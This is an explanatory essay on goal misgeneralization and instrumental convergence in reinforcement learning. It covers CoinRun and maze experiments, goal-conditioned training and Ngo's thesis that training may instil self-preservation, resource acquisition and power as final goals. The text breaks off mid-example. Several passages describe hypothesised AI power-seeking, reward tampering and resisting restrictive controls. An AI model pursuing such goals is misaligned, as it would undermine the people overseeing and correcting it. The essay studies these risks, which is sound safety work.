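# Why diversifying training goals may strengthen universally useful proxy goals

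## What is a proxy goal, and why train an agent on many goals?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in some environment, receives a numerical score for what it does, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Sometimes the agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the score during training. Varying the training goal should help, because whatever accompanies the score under one goal usually won't under the next. But some intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or getting into a locked area, help with almost any goal. Because these steps still accompany the score when the goal changes, some researchers argue that agents trained on many goals may come to value them for their own sake.

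### Reward, policy and value function

Reward is the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken the agent's behaviour. Designers write a rule that turns events in the environment into numbers. For example, a delivery robot might earn 1 when it hands a parcel to the right person and 0 otherwise.

The agent's policy, usually written π, assigns a probability to each action a that the agent could take in the current state of the environment, s. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, but no one writes a goal into the network. Training strengthens whatever internal process produced the rewarded action, and two quite different processes can produce the same action.

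A value function predicts future reward. For a state s, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward under the agent's policy, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A state that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value because reward usually follows it. For example, a robot waiting for the lift with the right parcel has received no reward yet, but an accurate value function already assigns that state a high value.

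### Proxy goals and goal misgeneralization

Suppose the delivery robot learns its job in a corridor with eight doors. Its designers want it to take each parcel to the person who ordered it, and they reward it exactly when it does. By chance, that person sits behind the same green door in every training episode (an episode is one attempt at the task). "Find the person who ordered this" and "go to the green door" therefore earn the same reward. If the person moves to another office after training, the robot may well steer around the chairs to the green door and leave the parcel there.

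The green door is a proxy goal, something the agent pursues that coincided with reward in training but is not what the designers intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a proxy goal as a second reward function whose best behaviour is nearly the same as the true goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" does almost as well as "go to the cheese". Another much-cited case is the video game CoinRun, where the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level.

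The proxy can survive training even if the cheese is sometimes outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation "distinguishing" when pursuing the proxy there can reduce true reward. Suppose such situations make up a share α of training, and training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best achievable, with total reward per episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, this loss is within the allowed margin. In the corridor, if the person sat elsewhere in one episode out of 200, a robot that always went to the green door would lose only 0.005 of its average reward. The theorem establishes that training can end with such a policy, but not whether it will, which depends on what is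 easier for the network to learn.

The robot's behavior at the green door is an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only for a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct. The term would not apply if the designers had mistakenly rewarded the robot for reaching the green door, because the fault would then lie in the reward rule. Nor would it apply to a robot that spins in circles when the office changes, because that robot has lost its competence, which is usually a milder failure.

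One of their experiments shows the contrast. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it had a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still got past obstacles without getting lost, but it was penalised repeatedly and scored far worse than an agent that did nothing would have. Its observations included past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

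Shah and colleagues say a system has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. They do not require an inner desire or stored representation. This makes the concept easy to test but somewhat loose, since several goals may fit the same behaviour.

Experiments can partly show which of those goals an agent carries into new surroundings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, and in some cases then trained them on a second object. They then put two objects in the maze, often ones the agent had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The training reward did not determine this choice, but a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs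 not used to fit the scores. Shape tended to influence the agents more than colour did. Agents also remained somewhat drawn to features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them, so replacing one training goal with another does not erase what the agent learned to seek before.

### Telling the agent its goal

A designer who worries about the green door has an obvious move: change the door from one episode to the next, and tell the robot which door it is. This is goal-conditioned training. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the state s and the stated goal g. At the start of each episode the training program draws a goal from some set, gives it to the agent as part of its input, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The reward rule changes with it, so that each goal g has its own reward function r_g, and training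 raises the average over all the goals drawn:

J(π) = E[r_g(s₀, a₀) + γ r_g(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_g(s₂, a₂) + …], with g drawn afresh for each episode.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used this arrangement to train a simulated robotic arm. In one task, the arm had to push a box to a target point g on a table. The target varied between episodes, and the agent received a reward of −1 at every step when the box was not close enough to it.

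Researchers developed the method to make learning more efficient, not to get rid of proxies. Experience with one goal teaches the agent something about the others. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent for many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. It credits Tom Schaul and colleagues in 2015 with the step to a single value function and a single policy that take the goal as input and generalize to new goals. When a robot arm failed to move a box to its target, Andrychowicz and colleagues also replayed the attempt as though the box's final position had been the target, so the agent could learn about one goal from failing at another. They report that training on many goals can be easier than training on one, even if the designer cares about only one. So designers have reasons to randomize goals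 whether or not they think about safety.

Training on many goals protects against proxies as a by-product. Suppose the program in the corridor example picks one of the eight doors with equal probability, announces it as the goal g, and gives a reward of 1 only for a delivery there. A robot that ignores the announcement and always heads for the green door now succeeds in one episode out of eight on average, while a robot that reads g and acts on it can succeed every time. Both scored 1 under the old training, but their average rewards can now differ by 7/8.

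The protection depends on how evenly the goals come up. If each episode allows a single delivery, a policy that doesn't read g does best by always picking the most common door, so its highest possible success rate equals that door's frequency. With eight equally likely doors, that rate is 0.125. If the green door comes up 99 times in 100, the rate is 0.99, and the designer again faces the problem that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, in which the revealing cases are too rare to matter.

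Safety researchers have used the same reasoning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many of the accidental correlations behind goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Giulio Starace's 2023 attempt to steer agents towards the intended goal by describing the task in ordinary language, which is goal-conditioned training with a sentence in place of a door number. These methods affect only what differs from goal to goal, as the doors do, and not what all the goals have in common.

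### Instrumental and final goals

If all eight doors are now locked and a single keycard that opens them all hangs near the robot's starting point, the robot has to fetch the card first, whichever door the program announces. Fetching the card is a universally useful subgoal, meaning that it raises the chance of reward under every goal in the training set.

A robot could pursue the card in two ways. It might fetch the card because the card opens the door it has to reach, in which case the card is an instrumental goal, one that the agent pursues because it helps to reach another. Or holding the card might be a final goal, which the agent pursues for itself even where it serves nothing else. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction for people. For a neural network it needs a test, and Ngo and colleagues supply one in an endnote. Their main text describes a policy as planning towards a goal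 when it represents possible outcomes internally, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. The endnote then suggests a strict reading of "consistently": the network must keep pursuing the goal even when doing so is not instrumentally useful. Only final goals pass. (The endnote calls them "terminal", which means the same.)

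To apply the test in the corridor, one could prop the doors open. A robot that values the card only for opening doors, and is competent enough to see that they are already open, drives past the hook. If the robot has come to value the card itself, it still goes to get it.

In richer settings it is harder to be sure that a thing has stopped being useful. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, and if it gave up nothing to get those resources, it might never stop acquiring more. An observer would see the agent collecting far more than its task seems to need, although it values the resources only as a means. Surplus gathering, which is collecting more of a resource than the current goal can use, therefore reveals a final goal only where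 the surplus really cannot help, or where the agent gives up more to get it than it could gain from it.

The paperclip case illustrates Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that certain instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them, even if their final goals differ.

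The thesis starts with an agent that already has final goals and can work out what would serve them. It doesn't address how the agent got those goals, and it doesn't claim that training will make agents want resources. Bostrom says that designers could build an agent with no final interest in its own survival, and that under fairly wide conditions such an agent would still protect itself as a means to its other ends. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo (2021) objects that the thesis covers the final goals an agent could possibly have, when the pressing question is which ones are likely to arise in the systems people build, and proposes a companion thesis about training. In the comments on the post, Ngo borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that almost all the possible ways of putting together a car leave out the steering wheel, which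 tells us very little about the cars people make.

If the robot seeks the keycard only to get through locked doors, its designers can change its behavior by opening the doors. But if training has made the keycard a final goal, the robot will look for keycards even when the doors are open or the building has no locks.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but that it could also repeatedly reinforce resource acquisition, because many real-world tasks require it. In the corridor, when the goal is randomized, going to the green door is rewarded in one episode out of eight, but the robot still has the card at every successful delivery.

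## How well does varied training remove accidental proxies?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used it for what became the standard demonstration of a proxy goal, and then to test how much variety it takes to remove one. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels with different terrain and monsters, but the coin was always against the wall at the far right.

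### Moving the coin

After training the agent, the researchers put the coin at random reachable places. The agent still dodged the monsters but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Ten training runs from different random starting points produced the same behaviour.

An agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it by accident, so counting coins understates the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. When Shah and colleagues ran their own version and made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed.

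The agent's policy and value function learned different proxies, so even "go to the end of the level" is too simple a description of what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the character could walk through. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the value function, trained alongside the policy, predicted the most reward when the character stood just short of the wall. The policy had learned something like "move right", and the value function something like "reach the wall". Both coincided with getting the coin in the training levels, so the reward could not correct either.

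Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in between zero and about 20 per cent of the training levels. They counted dying or getting stuck as a loss of competence, and finishing the level without the coin as goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

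Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels puts little pressure on a policy that only moves right. If such a policy misses a moved coin in 44.5 per cent of levels, as the crude program did in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, it loses roughly 0.02 × 0.445, or 0.9 per cent, of its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy can survive when the situations that expose it are rare enough, but their proof doesn't establish how rare that is for a real agent. In CoinRun, a loss of about 1 per cent seems to have been enough for training to change the agent's behaviour.

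Shah and colleagues got a similar result with a different training algorithm and a different kind of variation. They spread all the coins over the last 20 per cent of the level, rather than moving a few coins anywhere. Agents that had only seen coins in this stretch later collected coins anywhere in the level. The coin's position varied in steps of 10 per cent, so it lay short of the end in about two out of three training levels. This variation was enough, even with no training coins near the middle of the level, because running to the wall sometimes failed to earn the reward.

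The 100,000 levels of the original experiment varied far more than this, but that variety did not weaken the proxy. New terrain and monsters made the agent better at reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin always was. Variation removes a proxy only if, in some training cases, an agent pursuing the proxy scores worse than one pursuing the goal.

### When the separation is weak

Separating the proxy from the goal also has to lower the reward the agent gets by following the proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained a second agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner and kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region for each new agent. Performance on mazes with fully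 random cheese placement improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

The likely reason this differs from the result with 2 per cent of coins is that when the cheese is a few squares from the corner, heading for the corner is still a good way to start looking for it. Most of the mazes with a small region separate the corner from the cheese, but an agent that prefers the corner loses only a few steps in each. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level and finishes the level has lost that coin for good. How well varied training removes a proxy therefore depends on the total reward the agent loses by following it during training, not just on how many training cases separate the proxy from the goal.

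If two features always occur together in training, the reward can't determine which one the agent follows. In another of the maze experiments, the target was always a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young found that shape influenced their maze agents more than colour did, so the preference varies between similar experiments. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for yellow and traced it to an arbitrary detail, the colour channel of the image that the agent had learned to use to detect its target. About one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way, so training the same system twice may not produce the same proxy.

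### Layout, goal and usefulness

All of these experiments vary the layout, meaning where the walls, monsters and objects are. A designer can also vary the goal, or whether a particular subgoal helps. For the delivery robot, moving the furniture or the recipient's desk changes the layout, and announcing a different door changes the goal. Leaving the doors unlocked in some episodes changes whether the keycard is useful.

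The CoinRun experiment varied only the layout of the levels. Every level rewarded getting the coin, whether or not the coin had moved, and getting past the monsters always helped. The result is therefore good evidence that training can break a link between reward and a location. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to a subgoal when the designer changes the goal, a question on which there is less evidence overall.

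Of the small, controlled experiments, Brown and Young's come closest to testing this. Some of their maze agents were trained on one target object and then on another with the same colour or shape. If the first target is a red cross and the second a red ring, the agent ends up valuing red more than if only the second target had been red. It also values the ring shape much less than if the colour had changed too. An agent already drawn to red does well on red rings from the start, so it has little more reward to gain by learning about rings. Changing the goal therefore did not weaken the agent's preference for the shared feature, and that preference interfered with learning the new feature. Swapping the order of the two targets could also change the agent's final preferences considerably.

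These agents were trained on their goals one after another, without being told which goal was current. Goal-conditioned training mixes the goals together, so an earlier goal has less of a head start. But the shared feature is still present under every goal, so the finding about that feature carries over most naturally.

Telling the agent which goal to pursue also has limits. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger built a simple environment in which the input could specify some of the possible goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers often could not explain which one an agent would choose. They suggest that small features of the environment act as unintended instructions, so that slightly rearranging the objects can change which goal the agent pursues. If they are right, an agent can pursue the stated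 goal and still have proxies for everything that goal leaves unspecified.

### Varied tasks in language models

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accidental proxies are still a problem for language models, which train on far more varied material than a maze agent does. The researchers used a model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which a search is usually the right tool, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one training run, every factual question began with a tag resembling a label from a web index. The tag contained no information about whether a search was necessary.

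The researchers then gave the model the same mathematics problems with and without the tag. On a set of school-level word problems, it searched the web 40.1 per cent of the time with the tag and 0.9 per cent of the time without it. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6 and 2.7 per cent. A model trained on the same questions without tags showed a difference of less than 2 percentage points. On the word problems, the needless searches hardly affected accuracy (83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 without), so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed them.

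The training covered two quite different tasks, but the variety didn't help because the tag appeared with only one of them. The model never saw a tagged question that called for code. Tagging half of the mathematics problems as well would have supplied that case, just as placing a coin in the middle of the level did.

A case missing from training does not always produce a false link. Yang and colleagues also tried tags that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook, on the mathematics problems. This did little to make the model run code on tagged factual questions. They note that during training the model had improved from about 45 to 75 per cent on the factual questions, but hardly at all on the mathematics. Their explanation is that a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also matters. When they put the programming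 tags on the factual questions, which the model did learn, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. If competence does drive the effect, more capable agents could be more prone to such links, though one model that learned one of two tasks is limited evidence.

A change to the reward removed the false link. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the first model's reward by 0.5. The tag's effect fell to 0.3 points or less, with little or no loss of accuracy. The tag still appeared only on factual questions during training, so the penalty probably worked by separating the factual questions that needed a search from those that didn't. A model that searches whenever it sees the tag now loses reward on the tagged questions it could have answered unaided.

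### Finding the cases that matter

Designers can add a case that separates a proxy from the intended goal only if they know, or can find out, what the proxy is. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with diverse training, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training and nobody lists them. They cite an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. The remedy is easy to state once someone has noticed the rulers. Similarly, the developers of the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres suggested training it with a wider range of partners. They could suggest this because they had already seen the agent follow a bad partner.

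Some methods try to find cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy automatically. Minimax-regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, favours levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Armstrong and colleagues instead looked for the ambiguity after training. Their algorithm compared images from the original CoinRun levels with images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without using any rewards from the new levels. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, against 59.13 per cent for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without a human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. The algorithm is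 proprietary and the test covers one game with two obvious candidate goals, so it is unclear how well the method would work with hundreds of candidates.

### Varying whether a subgoal is useful

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the effect of varied training on a subgoal, which is closer to the keycard case. An agent on a grid received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and -1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward, but when a monster ran into an agent that had one, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and to concentrate on apples once the monsters are gone.

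The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, which almost always ended with monsters remaining, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples. Once the monsters were gone, an agent trained on 100-step episodes picked up shields at only about the rate of an agent moving at random, and it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior to the 25-step agent's in agents that gathered more keys than they had chests to open.

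The longer episodes worked because they included stretches in which a shield was useless and time spent fetching one meant fewer apples for the agent. The goal and the rules stayed the same. If the researchers had kept the episodes short and varied the goal instead, rewarding apples in one episode and pears in the next, nearly every episode would still have had monsters to fend off, and a shield would have been as useful as before.

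## What is the argument that useful subgoals survive as proxies?

If an agent has come to want shields for their own sake, switching its training goal from apples to pears won't remove that desire, because wanting shields still hardly hurts its performance. Ngo had made a general prediction of this kind in 2021, in the same post where he objected that Bostrom's thesis covers possible goals rather than likely ones.

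### Ngo's thesis about training

The prediction grew out of a doubt that engineers can first make a system intelligent and then give it any goal they like. Ben Garfinkel had pointed out that many arguments about AI risk assume they can. Ngo thinks this assumption poorly describes ordinary machine learning. An agent trained only on a very simple task never acquires complex skills, so training a capable agent requires demanding tasks, and those tasks also shape the agent's goals. Whether this is good depends on which goals the most effective training tends to produce.

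Ngo starts from the environments in which developers might train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), because too little is known about how neural networks represent goals to list the likely ones. The thesis is that a wide range of these environments would produce behaviour aimed at the same few goals, such as self-preservation. Ngo offered "training goal convergence thesis" as a clearer name after a reader complained that all sorts of things converge during training.

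Training might lead to such behaviour in two ways. It might give the agent some other final goal, and the agent then seeks resources because they serve that goal. This is close to Bostrom's thesis, applied to the goals that training produces. Or training might make resources themselves a final goal, which Ngo calls a convergent final goal. The delivery robot behaves the same way in either case, as long as every door in the corridor is locked.

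Ngo predicts that agents trained on a hard enough objective in rich enough environments will develop final goals of self-preservation, acquiring resources and knowledge, and gaining power. The training algorithm would instil these goals because agents that have them perform better in training, even if the agents don't work out that the goals are useful. Ngo suggests that humans may have developed similar final goals for many of the same reasons.

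A robot that fetches the card purely as a means gets exactly as much reward as one that also wants the card for its own sake, provided it reliably remembers what the card is for. Wanting the card therefore makes a robot "perform better" only if working out the card's usefulness each time is slow or error-prone.

Ngo qualified the prediction in three ways. One is that training environments differ from the real world and may reward different things. Ngo left self-improvement off the list for this reason, since an agent that can't improve itself during training has no chance to learn to want to. It could still work out after deployment that improving itself would serve its other goals. Ngo still expects agents to learn the goals on the list, because an environment rich enough to produce AGI would probably require agents to act over long periods, when some ways of gaining influence are useful.

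The training algorithm is also limited to local search. It adjusts the network in small steps from what the agent already does, so it can't reinforce a strategy that the agent never stumbles on. Ngo's example is reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward. An agent is unlikely to discover this by accident, so training is unlikely to instil it directly, although an agent that already wanted a high score might reason its way there. Ngo leaves open whether doing well on the training objective could itself become a convergent final goal, noting that evolution had trouble giving humans the goal of maximizing their genetic fitness. The limit matters less for simple subgoals, because a robot that starts each episode next to a keycard will soon pick it up by chance.

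The last limit is that Ngo set aside the possibility of earlier AI systems giving feedback that no group of people could produce. In that case, it becomes hard to say what kind of environment the new agent is training in. If the earlier systems only imitate what people would have said, little changes.

### A correlation that more tasks may not remove

Ngo and colleagues later restated the argument in terms of correlation: other things being equal, they expect a policy to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Their example is resource acquisition, which could remain correlated with reward after developers have widened the range of tasks, even if every reward is correct. In 2021, Ngo had predicted that agents would develop this goal. The later claim is more cautious, saying that training on many real-world tasks could consistently reinforce it. The argument also requires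 only that agents with this final goal perform no worse than agents without it.

The paper lists resource acquisition under "spurious correlations", which is slightly odd because the link between resources and reward is causal. A ruler in a photograph doesn't make a skin lesion malignant, but money and tools do help people finish projects. The mismatch is with the intention of the designers, who wanted the projects finished and didn't care whether the agent owned anything. The usual remedy is therefore harder to apply. Moving a coin is easy, but separating resources from success requires tasks in which resources are useless or take more effort to get than they are worth.

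A few such tasks might not be enough. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues observe that a correlation doesn't have to be perfect for training to reinforce the corresponding goal. A policy might learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails. If the designers left the doors unlocked on one floor, for instance, the robot might learn to want keycards everywhere except on that floor. The CoinRun result, in which moving 2 per cent of the coins largely corrected the agent's behaviour, doesn't rule this out, because an agent that runs right except when it sees a coin elsewhere would pass the same test.

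Another endnote explains why the same subgoals appear in arguments about both training and deployment. A goal that contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training for roughly the same reasons. The green door is a very different sort of proxy, because a robot that heads for it delivers the parcel to the wrong place when the recipient moves office, and somebody notices. A robot that wants keycards still delivers parcels, so ordinary performance measures may never reveal the extra goal.

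The support for this argument is mostly conceptual. Ngo and colleagues describe their work as a position paper that analyses existing findings, and they advise caution about phenomena that no one has yet cleanly observed or formalized. They support the step from correlation to goal with an analogy to evolution, which gave people goals, such as winning social approval, that correlated with genetic fitness in the ancestral environment.

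### Versions from 2025 onwards

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) applies the idea to Agent-3, an imagined system in a scenario about AI development in 2027. Agent-3 trains on video games, mathematics and coding problems, computer tasks and records of real AI research, and its developers keep adding new environments. Almost all of its feedback is automated, with other AIs judging whatever a program can't check. The case that Ngo set aside is part of this basic set-up.

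Kokotajlo considers several kinds of goal that Agent-3 might end up with, including proxies that correlated with reinforcement in training. Kokotajlo treats instrumentally convergent goals as a special case of these proxies, and stresses that, on this hypothesis, the system wants them as final goals. Learning important things and accumulating resources are often useful, so the system might develop drives like curiosity and a desire for more resources. It might also develop something like boredom, because highly repetitive situations are often traps. Boredom is a helpful addition to the usual list because it shows that the argument applies to any widely useful habit, even one unrelated to power.

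For contrast, Kokotajlo describes a more accidental proxy. Suppose that early in training Agent-3 plays thousands of games, many of which display a score. It might come to want such numbers to go up, and a score counter added to its workplace chat program would then distract it from its job. Most office tasks have no score counter, so training on them would do little to reinforce that desire, but many would still reward having more resources. Kokotajlo presents all of this as speculation and gives even odds that proxies of one sort or the other feature prominently in such a system's goals.

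Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also connect the pressure to generality. They argue that as developers optimize general-purpose systems for performance, generality and autonomy, optimization favours behaviour that gives the system more high-scoring options. Staying in operation and becoming more capable both do this. Controls that restrict the system remove some of those options, so optimization also favours resisting such controls. This argument concerns behaviour, and it works just as well if the system pursues these things purely as means.

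### The argument as five premises

Put together, these versions suggest the following argument.

1. Randomizing the training goal breaks the link between reward and things that help under only some goals. Researchers have observed this kind of effect, though mostly by varying the layout of an environment rather than the goal.
2. Some subgoals help under every goal in the training set. This is true by construction in examples like the locked corridor. For broad, realistic training it is a plausible conjecture.
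3. Training favours whatever goes consistently with reward. Experiments support this in part, but they also show that reward often leaves the choice between several candidates open.
4. What training favours in this way may become a final goal. This is a conjecture.
5. The agent goes on pursuing that goal in new settings. Researchers have observed this for simple proxies such as running to the right. For universally useful subgoals it is a conjecture.

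If all five hold, an agent trained on many goals could end up gathering resources that its current goal can't use.

The premises support the claim that a universally useful subgoal outlasts other proxies. They don't yet show that randomizing the goal strengthens that subgoal. That would require either that proxies compete, so that removing some strengthens the rest, or that the added tasks reinforce the subgoal more often than the old ones did. Ngo and colleagues describe resource acquisition as "consistently reinforced", which fits the second possibility better.

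Premise 2 has the most formal theory behind it. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Alex Turner and others, who defined the "power" of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They proved that the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states with high power. Goal randomization also draws reward functions at random, so the definition fits the corridor well. Holding the card is valuable on average because it opens all eight doors.

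It is less clear how widely such results apply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that theorems of this type can rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's final goals or its environment, which limits their support for a general thesis. The paper develops a more general framework in which power is a convergent instrumental goal. But in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis can't be used to predict what the agent will do. A robot choosing between a card for the east wing and one for the west wing might be in this position.

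The usefulness of a subgoal also doesn't determine how much of it an agent will seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example that most people pursue some money, but far fewer rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take control of the world. The amount is still undetermined if the subgoal becomes a final goal. If a robot only ever needed one keycard in training, wanting to carry one and wanting as many as possible would have earned the same reward, so the robot might end up with either desire.

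Premise 3 leaves out a difference between the keycard and the proxies in the earlier experiments. Running to the right earned the CoinRun agent all of its training reward. Holding a keycard earns the robot nothing until it also takes the parcel to the announced door, so a robot that wanted only keycards would fail in training. A universally useful subgoal can therefore survive only alongside some other goal or habit that completes the task, as in a robot that delivers its parcels and also collects keycards. Ngo and colleagues allow for this, since they expect that a policy could learn several goals, intended and unintended, which together determine what it does in a new situation.

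Fitness under training also does not determine a single set of motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that people have predicted that powerful AIs will want reward itself, a patchwork of context-dependent things, or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these predictions have the same justification, which is that an AI with those motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Some other factor has to determine which motives emerge, such as the tendency of networks to learn simpler goals more readily.

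The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least evidence. Fetching the card correlates with reward just as consistently when the robot values it only as a means, so the first three premises give no reason to expect the robot to value it as an end instead. The behaviour of agents that kept gathering shields or keys is suggestive, but their training hardly varied the goal.

There is better evidence that the mistake would matter if it happened. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an assistant that learns what a person wants by watching her choices. If she picks vegetables over ice cream, the assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables, when she could be eating them as a means to something else. The paper uses a simple example to show that an agent that treats means as ends can produce highly undesirable outcomes in certain environments. The error here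 is in the reward function the assistant learns, whereas premise 4 is about what an agent comes to want when its reward is correct.

For premise 5, Ngo and colleagues argue that capable systems perform well on unfamiliar tasks because the ways they represent the world carry over to new tasks, and that their goals will probably carry over too. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. Further training might correct an unwanted goal after deployment, and Ngo has agreed that there won't be a sharp line between training and use. But the correction can come late, as in an experiment by Shah and colleagues where an agent that never stopped learning cut down every tree before it learned to leave some to regrow.

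### From separate drives to a single broad goal

Ngo's later post *Value systematization* describes how drives to learn things and stockpile supplies might turn into a broader desire for control over the world. In value systematization, an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

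Ngo expects an AGI's early values to stay close to the strategies that earned it reward. Some, such as honesty and obedience, would be welcome. Others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, would be welcome only in some contexts, and a few, such as stockpiling resources for itself, would be unwelcome but rewarded by mistake. At first the agent would probably behave acceptably, because a grab for power would conflict with too many of its values. The danger is that curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling could merge into "gaining power over the world", and that this broader value could weaken the influence of the good ones. Merging can also help, since human morality and cooperation with other AIs might combine into benevolence towards other agents.

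Two pressures determine how far this goes. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which favours replacing several values with one, but training changes a network gradually, which tends to preserve the values it already has. Ngo thinks early AGIs may hold on to their values more than people do, because they are less constrained in size and data. Ngo also says that AI systems have not yet shown a corresponding high-level process even for beliefs. The nearest thing is "grokking", in which a network trained long after its error has levelled off becomes much better at handling new cases.

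One reader of the post found it more plausible that an AI would seek power as a means to an end, as political movements do. Ngo replied that an AI's final goals are probably related to whatever training rewarded, which will probably include curiosity, tools and stockpiling. This reply assumes premise 4, so value systematization can't independently support that premise.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources in general, and if it is simpler for the network to represent, the broader value may disappear. More varied training would make this less likely. If one task requires money, another computing time and a third access to a building, an AI that values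 only money is less well prepared for two of the three, so the broader value has an advantage.

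## Which features still predict reward once goals are randomized?

In the locked corridor, every successful delivery involves the keycard, whichever door the program announces. But having the card does not stay perfectly correlated with reward when the goal varies, because a robot can hold the card and still go to the wrong door. A small example lets us calculate how strong the correlation is and how randomizing the goal changes it.

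### Ten locations and a key

In this hypothetical example, a building has ten locations, one of which is the goal. In each episode, the agent gets a key with probability 0.7. Whether or not it gets the key, it ends at the goal with probability 0.1 if it is a beginner, the same as wandering at random, or 0.9 if it is skilled. An agent that misses the goal is equally likely to end at any of the other nine locations. The reward is 1 if the agent has the key and ends at the goal, and 0 otherwise.

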